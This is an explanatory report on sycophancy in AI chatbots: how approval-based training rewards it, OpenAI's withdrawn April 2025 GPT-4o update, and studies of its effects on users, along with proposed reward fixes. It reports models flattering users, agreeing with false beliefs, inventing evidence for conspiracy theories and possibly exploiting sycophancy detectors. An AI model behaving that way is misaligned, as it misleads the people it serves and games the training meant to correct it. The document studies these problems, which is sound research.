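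They then had a second model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on the questions with a positive gap and fell on the others. This was almost guaranteed, because the same reward model measured the gaps and picked the replies. More usefully, gaps measured on one model's replies predicted how sycophancy changed in another's. The second model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

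Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps may partly reflect tone. To get agreeing replies, they told the model to support the user and never admit that the user might be wrong, which probably made those replies sound more confident and encouraging. Some questions also had no wrong answer to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

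OpenAI has described this problem in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using at the time. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

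OpenAI trains its models with rewards for answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that follow its written rules for model behaviour, and that users like. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". In the terms used above, the credit for other qualities became too small to cancel the gap.

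OpenAI's checks before release included no test for sycophancy, and they didn't stop the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked it, and OpenAI went ahead. The trial relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. Like the new reward, it measured approval, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to win approval in the wrong way.

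In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This was the company's own early assessment. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and it hasn't shown what would have happened without the thumbs-up reward. The experiments in which extra flattery didn't raise a chatbot's ratings also suggest that people in the user trial may have liked the update for its other improvements, such as more recent information, and put up with the flattery.

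### Whose ratings count

A user who believes that muscle turns into fat may dislike being told otherwise, but a paid rater who knows better has less reason to. The penalty for disagreement depends heavily on who rates the replies. Suppose one rater in five holds the false belief and chooses the agreeing reply 80% of the time, while the other four choose it 40% of the time. Because the better-informed raters are the majority, the agreeing reply is chosen only 48% of the time overall, and training at strength 5 reduces the model's agreement from 50% to about 40%.

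Many raters judge answers to questions that someone else asked. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe them as paid annotators, often working through contractors or crowdwork sites. Sharma and colleagues asked people to choose between a response that agreed with someone else's misconception and one that explained why it was wrong. They usually chose the explanation, though less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot.

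Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, because that person is more likely to hold the belief expressed in the prompt. They didn't test this, but a later study from Meta's AI laboratory, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), compared three public datasets in a way that gives some idea of whether it is right. The researchers had an AI model grade how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

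| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers imagining they had written the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The last column fits the conjecture. When users wanted to hear something untrue, such as that they hadn't treated someone badly, the real users of Chatbot Arena favoured agreement far more than the workers playing users did. But across all claims, the workers favoured it slightly more. The datasets also contain different kinds of questions and responses, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rating one's own conversation.

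Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and appears mostly where agreement is appropriate. They think this undermines the simple account that people's choices teach models to flatter. Their evidence does count against a general taste for flattery, but the weak preference is less reassuring once the many pairs with equally agreeable responses are left out. In the remaining pairs, raters chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, almost the same as the 60% in the illustration.

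The researchers also point out that raters who reward agreement with valid claims may teach a model to agree in general. A reward model has to infer why the agreeing response won. If most of the users in its data were right, it could learn "agree with the user" as easily as "say what is true". However, the researchers examined only the raters' choices and didn't train a model on them to see which it would learn.

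Raters can also penalize a correction of a belief they don't hold. In Stein and Meyersohn's study, readers were more suspicious of journalists who corrected a claim, even when the readers had already doubted the claim. If raters feel the same way about chatbots, using expert raters will reduce the penalty but not remove it.

### Written principles and checkable answers

Developers train models on more than people's likes and dislikes. The reward model for Claude 2 already combined human choices about helpfulness with an AI model's judgements about harmlessness. Developers now often have an AI model grade responses against written principles, and on subjects such as mathematics they can reward a model for an answer that a program has checked. Neither method relies on a human rater who might be upset by a correction.

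Written principles can still reward agreement by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. For social harmony, Claude wrote that the grader should reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the grades.

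For each of 20 values, the researchers compared instructions that emphasised the value with instructions that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for the others. The difference grew as training went on, from 0.3 percentage points after ten steps to 3 points after 1,000.

Three points is a small effect, and the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to produce it. When they picked 20 values at random, some increased agreement and some reduced it. The experiment shows that a developer can replace human raters and still have the problem, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

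Rewarding checkable answers may not make a model less likely to side with users on matters of opinion, even though it should be the safest kind of reward. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested OLMo 3, a model whose developers have published its training data and the versions from each stage. It sided with the user's opinion on philosophy, politics and language research 82% of the time before the stage that rewarded checkable answers, and 94% of the time afterwards. It isn't clear why, and a second model that went through a similar stage hardly changed.

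### Models that agree before anyone rates them

Models are often sycophantic before approval training starts, which is the strongest objection to blaming that training. Yang and colleagues ran three tests of sycophancy on successive versions of three open models. Training on human or AI preferences raised the scores in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In all nine, the model trained only on example conversations already scored at least 92% as high as it did after preference training.

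The example conversations may be a bigger source of sycophancy than the preferences. Yang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside each model that correlated with agreeing with the user, and measured how strongly different training texts produced it. The four datasets that produced it most strongly were all collections of example conversations. The models also saw 7 to 43 times as many of these examples as preference comparisons.

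Even so, the preferences leaned the way the reward-gap account predicts, since in all three models the preferred responses produced the pattern more strongly than the rejected ones. Some scores also had little room to rise. One model already sided with users' opinions 92% of the time before preference training, so a reward gap could not have added much.

These tests also can't rule out an indirect route. Larger commercial models that had been through preference training wrote many of the example conversations, so a small model could pick up sycophancy from their writing without being trained on ratings itself. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and the possibility that larger models develop differently.

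A broader study helps reconcile these results with the theory. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 versions of 30 open models, from early training to release. They gave each model a short moral story and a verdict on it, then had a user disagree. Most of the models already gave way to users before the later stages of training, which made some models give way more and others less.

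But the later stages largely determined which questions a model gave way on. In the families that Huang and Cai compared most closely, a model's pattern before these stages predicted little of its final pattern. Its pattern straight after preference training predicted most of it, partly because that version is so close to the final one. Still, models that started from the same point and went through different later training gave way on different questions.

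Reward gaps would produce roughly this pattern. Shapira and colleagues found gaps in favour of agreement on some questions and against it on others, so training could make a model more sycophantic about one subject and less so about another while barely changing its average sycophancy. Huang and Cai didn't measure the gaps, so their results are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it.

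If sycophancy can fall during training, developers should be able to reduce it on purpose. Anthropic reported in 2026 that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. It also found slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. The two changes may be unrelated, but a model can also learn to contradict people too readily.

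## What disagreement and agreement each cost the user

A chatbot that contradicts its users can mislead them when it is wrong. People who are persuaded by good arguments they dislike may be persuaded by bad ones too, and few of them check the facts during a conversation. Disagreement can also make people trust a source less, which makes it harder for the source to correct them again. But agreement can leave people more confident in a mistake and less willing to put it right.

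### Arguing people into false beliefs

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot persuades people better when it argues for the truth. Across four experiments, they asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to talk to a chatbot that argued either for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

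The table shows how far belief moved on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, average belief started at 55.

| Chatbot | After arguments for the theory | After arguments against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
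| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

One participant thought there was a 49% chance that the government spreads chemtrails to control people's behaviour. After ordinary GPT-4o supported the idea with invented evidence, the participant's answer rose to 99%.

None of the experiments had a control group that talked about something else. The 25.7-point gap between the two groups in the first experiment is well supported, but dividing it into a rise and a fall requires assuming that belief would otherwise have stayed the same. This is reasonable, since belief hardly changed in the control groups of similar experiments.

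The truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut the rise in belief by about two thirds, partly because it failed to argue for the theory in 15% of the conversations with that instruction, often arguing against it instead. Even without the instruction, GPT-5.2 promoted the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was supposed to and mostly argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was meant to convince.

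A chatbot can mislead someone without lying, by picking out suggestive facts and leaving out the context. In the quarter of ordinary GPT-4o's conversations where its claims were most accurate, its arguments for the theory still raised belief by 11.5 points.

People's ratings of the chatbots did little to protect them from being misled. In the first experiment, they thought the chatbot arguing for the theories made stronger arguments than the one arguing against them (4.11 compared with 3.84 out of 5) and was less adversarial. They considered the two about equally unbiased. But when the researchers pooled all four experiments and counted only the conversations in which the chatbot followed its instructions, the chatbot that argued against the theories got slightly better ratings. The researchers don't explain the difference. It is safer to conclude that people couldn't reliably spot the misleading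 chatbot than that they preferred it.

The new false beliefs were easy to correct. In the first experiment, a second conversation rebutting the false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. The researchers corrected everyone straight away for ethical reasons, so nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted. The participants had also chosen theories they were unsure about, and someone who firmly rejects a theory may be harder to convince of it.

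If true and false arguments persuade people equally well, a chatbot's disagreement improves users' beliefs on average only when the chatbot is right in more than half of the disagreements. A chatbot that is usually right can still be wrong in most of them. Suppose users correctly answer 95% of the yes-or-no questions they raise, a chatbot correctly answers 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chatbot will wrongly contradict users on 9.5% of questions and rightly contradict them on 4.5%, so about two thirds of its corrections will be mistakes. Its disagreement helps on average only on subjects where it is right more often than they are.

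### Trust and the next correction

In the earlier example, a source's denial lowered a listener's belief in a claim from 0.80 to 0.58 and her trust in the source from 0.60 to 0.44. Suppose the source now denies a second, unrelated claim that she also gives a 0.80 chance of being true. She would expect a denial 32.4% of the time if the claim were true and 67.6% of the time if it were false:

belief in the second claim = (0.80 × 0.324) ÷ (0.80 × 0.324 + 0.20 × 0.676) = 0.66

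If she had trusted the source as much as she did at first, her belief would have fallen to 0.58. The first correction therefore weakened the second by about 8 points out of 100.

The table continues the example through four false claims, to each of which she initially assigns a probability of 0.80. It compares a source that denies all four with one that agrees with all four.

| False claim | Belief after a denial | Trust after a denial | Belief after agreement | Trust after agreement |
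|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Second | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Third | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Fourth | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

By the fourth claim, the user hardly trusts the source that corrects her, but its denial still makes her beliefs slightly more accurate. The source that agrees with her makes her beliefs less accurate each time, and she trusts it more and more. The greater danger is that she stops listening to the source that corrects her and goes to the one that agrees.

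Few people are wrong about everything, so a source can regain trust by agreeing with them when they are right. After the first denial, agreeing with her on two other claims she believes at 0.80 would raise her trust from 0.44 to 0.63. If she instead learned that the first denial was correct, her trust would rise from its original 0.60 to 0.73, and the next denial would lower her belief to 0.51.

In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) tested how people judge advisers when they can't find out who was right. In one experiment, 46 people saw two boxes of dots for less than a fifth of a second and guessed which held more. They then heard a recorded adviser's opinion and could revise their answer. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that people's first guesses were right about 71% of the time.

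Of the four advisers, two were right about 80% of the time and two about 60%, and one in each pair agreed with the participant more often than the other. When participants were wrong, the accurate but disagreeable adviser contradicted them about five times in six, while the inaccurate but agreeable one supported them about as often.

Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. They trusted the accurate advisers more, though an adviser's agreement also raised their trust somewhat. The other half never learned whether they were right. They trusted the agreeable advisers more, and an adviser's accuracy made no detectable difference to their ratings.

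Advisers who agreed more often also had more influence on people's confidence in their answers. This may partly reflect how people respond to agreement in general, rather than trust in a particular adviser. Even without the tone, accurate advisers had somewhat more influence than inaccurate ones, so people apparently noticed some difference in accuracy that didn't show in their ratings.

Counting dots involves no politics or pride, and the advisers gave no reasons, whereas a chatbot can earn trust by explaining itself. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, people's trust in generative AI rose by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale after the chatbot argued against their theory, and by 0.52 points after it argued for the theory. Under Bayes' rule, someone who is unsure of a claim should lose almost no trust in a chatbot that disputes it, but a rise in trust requires something more, such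 as good explanations.

However, Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more moved further in either direction, by about 5 points for each standard deviation of trust. A chatbot that lost people's trust could therefore become less able to correct or mislead them.

There is less evidence that users leave a chatbot because it corrects them. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 15.7% of participants who had a chatbot dropped out, and the rate did not differ significantly between the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions. But participants received a bonus for finishing, which gave them a reason to put up with a chatbot they disliked, whereas someone using a free chatbot at home can switch to another in seconds.

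### How long a correction lasts

Most experiments measure belief within minutes of a correction. *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries* notes in its introduction that most pandemic research paid little attention to how long effects lasted.

In 2020 and 2021, one team tested fact-checks of four COVID-19 myths, including the claims that antibiotics could treat the disease and that the Chinese government had made the virus as a bioweapon. The team randomly assigned people in the United States and Great Britain to read the fact-checks or unrelated articles, then surveyed them again about a month later in the United States and two months later in Britain.

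Right after reading the fact-checks, people rated the myths 0.23 points less accurate on a four-point scale in the United States and 0.25 points less accurate in Britain. By the next survey, neither effect was detectable. Probably at most about a quarter of the American effect and about a third of the British one survived. Reading the same fact-checks again didn't detectably make the effect larger or longer-lasting.

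The people in this study were hearing about the pandemic constantly, which may have drowned out the corrections. Other messages have had longer-lasting effects. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand's 2024 paper, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, the fall in belief was still there two months after the conversation. A chatbot that answers a person's own reasons may give them more to remember than an article does, but nobody has compared the two on the same false claim over the same period.

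A correction could also do harm by making people doubt things that are true. The COVID-19 fact-checks detectably reduced belief in true claims about the disease in only one of six tests, by 0.03 points. But *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* reports larger drops from some ways of countering misinformation. In the United States, five of the six approaches it covers reduced belief in false statements, and several also made people more sceptical of true ones. With one approach, belief in true statements fell almost as much as belief in false ones (0.13 points compared with 0.14). A chatbot that merely encourages users to be suspicious could have the same effect.

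It is hard to weigh the benefit of a correction against the loss of trust it causes because both can fade. If the correction wears off in a month but the user's distrust lasts for a year, she could end up worse informed than if the chatbot had said nothing. The correction does little harm if the distrust wears off first. Researchers would have to track both in the same people to find out which lasts longer.

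### Feeling in the right

The best-known evidence on how agreement can harm users comes from research on disputes with other people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a real dispute from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that sided with either the poster or the forum. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

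The table shows the effect of approval compared with disapproval. All scales run up to 7. "Repair" means apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour.

| Effect of approval | Imagined dispute, 804 people | Imagined dispute, 801 people | Own conflict, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
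| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received a disapproving response apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an approving one. This may be partly because the approving response was less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

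In the second experiment, an AI model wrote every reply, but the researchers told half the participants that a person had written theirs. Participants rated the reply higher when they thought it came from a person, and their moral trust in its writer was more than a point higher. But the supposed author made no detectable difference to how strongly they felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

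The main weakness is that there was no neutral chatbot. In the live conversations, the disapproving chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to an earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). The approving one sided with people about as often as commercial chatbots do, so it was more realistic. The 1.03-point difference could come from approval making people feel more in the right, condemnation making them feel less so, or both. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval.

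No one knew who was at fault in the live conflicts either, so some of the people who became readier to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. Ibrahim and colleagues later tested 1,099 people with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, and found that a single sycophantic conversation didn't make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Their test used different questions, but it suggests that much of the gap Cheng and colleagues found may depend on what they compared approval with.

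### Examples that support a wrong guess

A chatbot can also mislead people by choosing examples that fit what they already think, even if it doesn't praise them or say anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show why this would mislead even someone who reasons perfectly from the examples, as long as she thinks the chatbot picked them without regard to her opinion.

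Suppose people are trying to work out a rule for sets of three numbers. They think "even numbers" and "even numbers that go up by 2" are equally likely, and the first is correct. If one in ten sets of even numbers goes up by 2, a set such as 8-10-12 is ten times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one.

Half the people tell the chatbot that they suspect the narrow rule, and it gives them a set that goes up by 2. By Bayes' rule, their belief in the narrow rule rises from 50% to 91%. The other half suggest the broad rule and get any set of even numbers. Nine in ten of them see a set that rules out the narrow rule, while the rest happen to see one that goes up by 2 and also end up at 91%. The average belief in the narrow rule is:

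(0.5 × 0.91) + (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.91) = 0.50

As a group, the users have learned nothing, but almost all of them are now more certain. If the chatbot had ignored their guesses and given everyone a random set of even numbers, the average belief in the narrow rule would have fallen to 9%. Batista and Griffiths prove that, in general, choosing examples based on each user's guess leaves the average belief in every possible rule unchanged.

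They then tested 557 people on a similar puzzle. Everyone began with 2-4-6 and had three rounds to find the rule, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each round, participants guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right. GPT-5.1 gave them a new set of numbers between rounds.

| The chatbot's examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
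| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1's own choice | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People with the ordinary chatbot found the rule one-fifth as often as those who saw random examples, and they became more confident while getting it wrong. A fifth version, told to flatter people but not told how to choose examples, did no worse than the ordinary one (11.8% found the rule). So the choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the flattery.

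Examples chosen to contradict people's guesses didn't clearly help more than examples that fitted them, because the difference was too small to rule out chance. One possible reason is that a set such as 2-8-14 disproves "goes up by 2" but suggests another wrong rule, that the steps are equal. To be useful, a chatbot should show people a fair sample of the evidence rather than oppose whatever they think.

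The random examples may also have driven some people away. About 16% of that group never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose examples fitted their guesses. If the people who dropped out were stuck, the 29.5% is a little too high. The dropout also hints that people may leave a source that keeps proving them wrong, as in the listener example.

Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that a number puzzle is abstract and that little depends on the answer. But the puzzle has a correct answer, unlike the disputes in Cheng and colleagues' live conversations.

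### Three weeks of agreement

For their three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues picked topics on which agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Each week they asked people how inclined they were to take a personal problem to the chatbot and, separately, to close friends and family.

People still preferred friends and family to the chatbot on average, but the gap was 0.37 points narrower on a seven-point scale for the sycophantic chatbot than for the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they didn't spend detectably less time with other people.

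The researchers think friends suffered by comparison with the sycophantic chatbot. People with the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot, while for those with the sycophantic one the difference was only 0.13. The smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in social satisfaction between the two groups. But the researchers randomly assigned only the chatbots, so something else could have affected both how understood people felt and how socially satisfied they were.

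Some expected harms didn't appear. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one had no detectable effect on people's intellectual humility or on how well they felt other people understood them. But people who used it reported stronger intentions to act on its advice, which was more self-centred and less considerate of others than the other chatbots' advice. If they followed it, some of the harm may have fallen on the people around them, which a survey of users could easily miss.

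### Comparing the costs

Costello and colleagues' first experiment allows the most direct comparison, because it measured belief and trust in the same people. Arguments for a conspiracy theory raised belief by 1.19 standard deviations, and arguments against it lowered belief by 1.06. The change in trust in AI differed between the two groups by only 0.09 standard deviations. For people who are unsure, at least in a single conversation, whether the chatbot is right matters far more than any goodwill it loses by disagreeing.

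Cheng and colleagues' seven-point scales allow a rougher comparison. In the live conversations, approval changed how strongly people felt they were in the right about twice as much as it changed their rating of the response. A developer who looked only at the ratings would see a modest improvement and miss the larger change in how people judged themselves.

The remaining harms are hard to compare. Examples that fitted people's guesses left them about one standard deviation more confident than examples that contradicted those guesses, while three weeks of sycophancy lowered social satisfaction by 0.2 standard deviations. The first effect is about five times as large, but few people would mind being overconfident about a number puzzle for five minutes. Being slightly less happy with one's friends for years would be a real loss, though the sycophancy study was too short to show whether that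 happens.

How much a user loses also depends on the alternative, since part of the harm from agreement is missing out on better advice. Ordinary GPT-5.1 did badly on the number puzzle compared with a fair sample of evidence. But in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, advice from an ordinary, sycophantic chatbot still brought people closer to the right answer than deciding without any help.

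## Feedback that could tell dislike from harm

A user may give a correction a low rating because it was wrong, because it was rude, or because she didn't want to hear it. Approval training treats all three alike. A developer could adjust the reward to correct for users' dislike of disagreement, or collect feedback that depends less on it. Researchers have suggested several ways of doing this, but they have tried few of them on real users and even fewer in training.

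### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues would keep users' ratings but subtract an amount from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model agree with such beliefs more often than it did beforehand:

penalty = ln(A ÷ C) ÷ β

Here β is the optimisation strength, A is the average of e^(β × reward) across the starting model's agreeing replies, and C is the same average across its corrections. If the result is negative, the penalty is zero.

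If there is only one possible agreeing reply and one possible correction, the penalty equals the gap between their rewards. In the earlier illustration, a gap of 0.41 raised agreement from 50% to 88% at strength 5. Subtracting 0.41 from the agreeing reply's reward keeps agreement at 50%. If raters care enough about accuracy to favour the correction, there is no penalty, and training still makes the model agree less. The penalty doesn't change how corrections rank against each other, so the model still learns to prefer clear corrections to muddled ones.

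However, the starting model sets the standard. If it agrees with nine in ten false claims, the trained model can too, and Yang and colleagues found that starting models are often already very sycophantic.

Calculating a separate penalty for every question would take too much computing, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all questions, which limits agreement only on average. Suppose a model starts by agreeing half the time with the false belief in each of two questions, and the reward gap is +0.41 on one and −0.41 on the other. Training at strength 5 raises agreement to 88% on the first and lowers it to 12% on the second. The average is still 50%, so the shared penalty is zero, even though the model now agrees with the first false belief much more often.

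Either version requires the developer to know which beliefs are false and to detect which replies agree with them. Another AI model could detect agreement, but people often imply their views instead of stating them, and neutral replies are hard to tell from mild endorsements. A model in training may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

One likely mistake is to confuse agreement with warmth. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had an AI model reword Reddit comments that told people they were in the wrong. The new versions acknowledged the other person's perspective, and 98% kept the original verdict, but common measures of sycophancy scored them as much more sycophantic. *FIGS* (2026) describes a useful check using pairs of replies with the same warm opening and the same reasoning but opposite conclusions. A sycophancy detector that flags both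 replies is responding to the warmth, and penalizing a model based on that detector would train it to be cold.

Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a model with their penalty. They cite a 2024 study in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted an agreement score from the reward and got less sycophantic replies by generating several and keeping the one with the highest adjusted reward. Nobody has measured whether the smallest possible penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

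### Ratings once the consequences are known

If a shopping chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a cheap television has the 8K resolution she wants, she will be pleased with the advice until she gets the television home. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, therefore proposed collecting the rating after the outcome is known. Waiting for real purchases would be slow, so they had an AI model play the customer, decide what to buy, learn whether it was suitable and only then rate the chatbot. Whether the television has 8K resolution doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can't earn a better rating by raising false hopes.

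The researchers compared a version of Llama 3 8B trained on these later ratings with one trained on ratings given straight after the conversation. Two hundred people with a shopping requirement to meet each used one of the models. They rated the service, found out whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and rated the service again.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
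|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on the price. Immediate ratings barely differed between a chatbot that left people worse off on average and one that helped them.

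This is good evidence that the timing of a rating matters, but it doesn't test unwelcome corrections. The shoppers had no prior belief for the chatbot to contradict, and the honest chatbot lost almost no immediate approval. The training ratings also came from an AI model, not from people. On a separate test of sycophancy, where lower scores are better, training on later ratings improved the model's score only from 0.685 to 0.667, while training on immediate ratings worsened it to 0.700.

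Later ratings should still help with corrections if people find out who was right. In Pescetelli and Yeung's study, learning of their mistakes led participants to trust accurate advisers more. But someone who believes that muscle turns into fat may never face a consequence that shows otherwise. Outcomes can also be misleading. A person might follow a chatbot's good advice to apologise, get a rude reply and blame the chatbot.

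### Raters who don't hold the belief

A developer could ask someone other than the user to rate the reply, since raters who don't hold the false belief have less reason to mark down a correction.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that this may matter most when the stakes are high. Among the real users of Chatbot Arena, the preference for the more agreeable response grew from 7.8 percentage points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high. Among the paid workers in HH-RLHF, it shrank from 12.5 points to 2.9, and in Community Alignment it stayed below 2 points. Differences between the datasets' conversations may explain some of the contrast.

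The researchers suggest recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing the data so that examples rewarding agreement aren't concentrated in cases where users need correcting. They haven't trained a model on data collected or rebalanced this way.

Outsiders can share a user's misconception if it is common, and on moral questions they may disagree with one another. Isley and colleagues showed people disputes in which both the top Reddit comment and an AI model had blamed the person asking. Participants judged that person not to be in the wrong 27% of the time. Outsiders also know only what the user chose to tell the chatbot, and they can't say whether the reply helped her.

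### Approval from people who usually disagree

Choosing raters who don't hold the challenged belief requires the developer to know what everyone believes. Bridging-based ranking avoids this by inferring people's viewpoints from their past ratings. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) explains that this method usually ranks items by how much groups that normally disagree all approve of them.

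X's Community Notes works this way. People rate a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and the system fits this formula, as Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, set it out:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The last term accounts for approval that comes from sharing a viewpoint. The note's score is what remains, and X uses it to decide whether to publish the note.

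Suppose a chatbot's developer applied the same formula to three replies to a false claim popular with Republicans. Three quarters of the raters are Republicans, the overall average is 0.4, and all raters are equally lenient. Republicans have a viewpoint of 1, and Democrats have a viewpoint of −1.

| Reply | Republicans' rating | Democrats' rating | Plain average | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
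| Agrees with the claim | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Corrects the claim | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Says the issue is complicated | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.45 |

A plain average ranks agreement above correction. Bridging ranks correction above agreement, but it ranks the evasive reply above both. On X, where a note normally needs a score of at least 0.40, only the evasive reply would pass.

Li and colleagues foresee this problem in their proposal to train AI models on such scores. Their reward model would predict how different kinds of people would rate a note, then calculate the note's bridging score. They warn that a model trained only to maximise the score could settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, or learn to write notes that seem neutral and well sourced but are wrong. To counter the blandness, they suggest also rewarding notes that try something new. Their paper is a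 research plan and doesn't report any training.

The existing system gives some grounds for optimism. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the programme across languages, cites early research suggesting that notes rated helpful also tend to be accurate, at least on some subjects. It adds that bridging can't help if no volunteer writes a note on a post.

Bridging also needs a lot of ratings. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had met X's other main requirements. About a third were rated well enough to pass eventually but didn't have enough ratings yet. A private conversation with a chatbot would normally have only one rater, so a developer would have to rely heavily on predicted ratings.

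Not all disagreements follow party lines, either. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X places each person on a single viewpoint scale to avoid fitting the model to noise, though it expects to add more scales. On one scale, a Republican and a Democrat who both distrust vaccines look like opponents who agree.

### Measuring whether beliefs became more accurate

All these methods still use approval, or a correction to it, as a substitute for what the user learned. A developer could measure that directly by asking people about a claim whose truth is known, after randomly assigning some of them to read the reply:

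reward = average error without the reply − average error with it

The condescending correction in the earlier example lowered confidence in a false belief from 60% to 40%. If that were its average effect, it would score 20 points. The wrong reply that its reader ignored would score zero.

The comparison group is essential because unreliable answers change on their own, but it makes the method expensive. If people's answers typically vary by about 30 points, comparing 200 people who see a reply with 200 who don't gives a margin of error of roughly 6 points. A developer couldn't do that for millions of replies. Comparing whole versions of a chatbot would be more practical, as would training a model to predict belief changes, though the chatbot could learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

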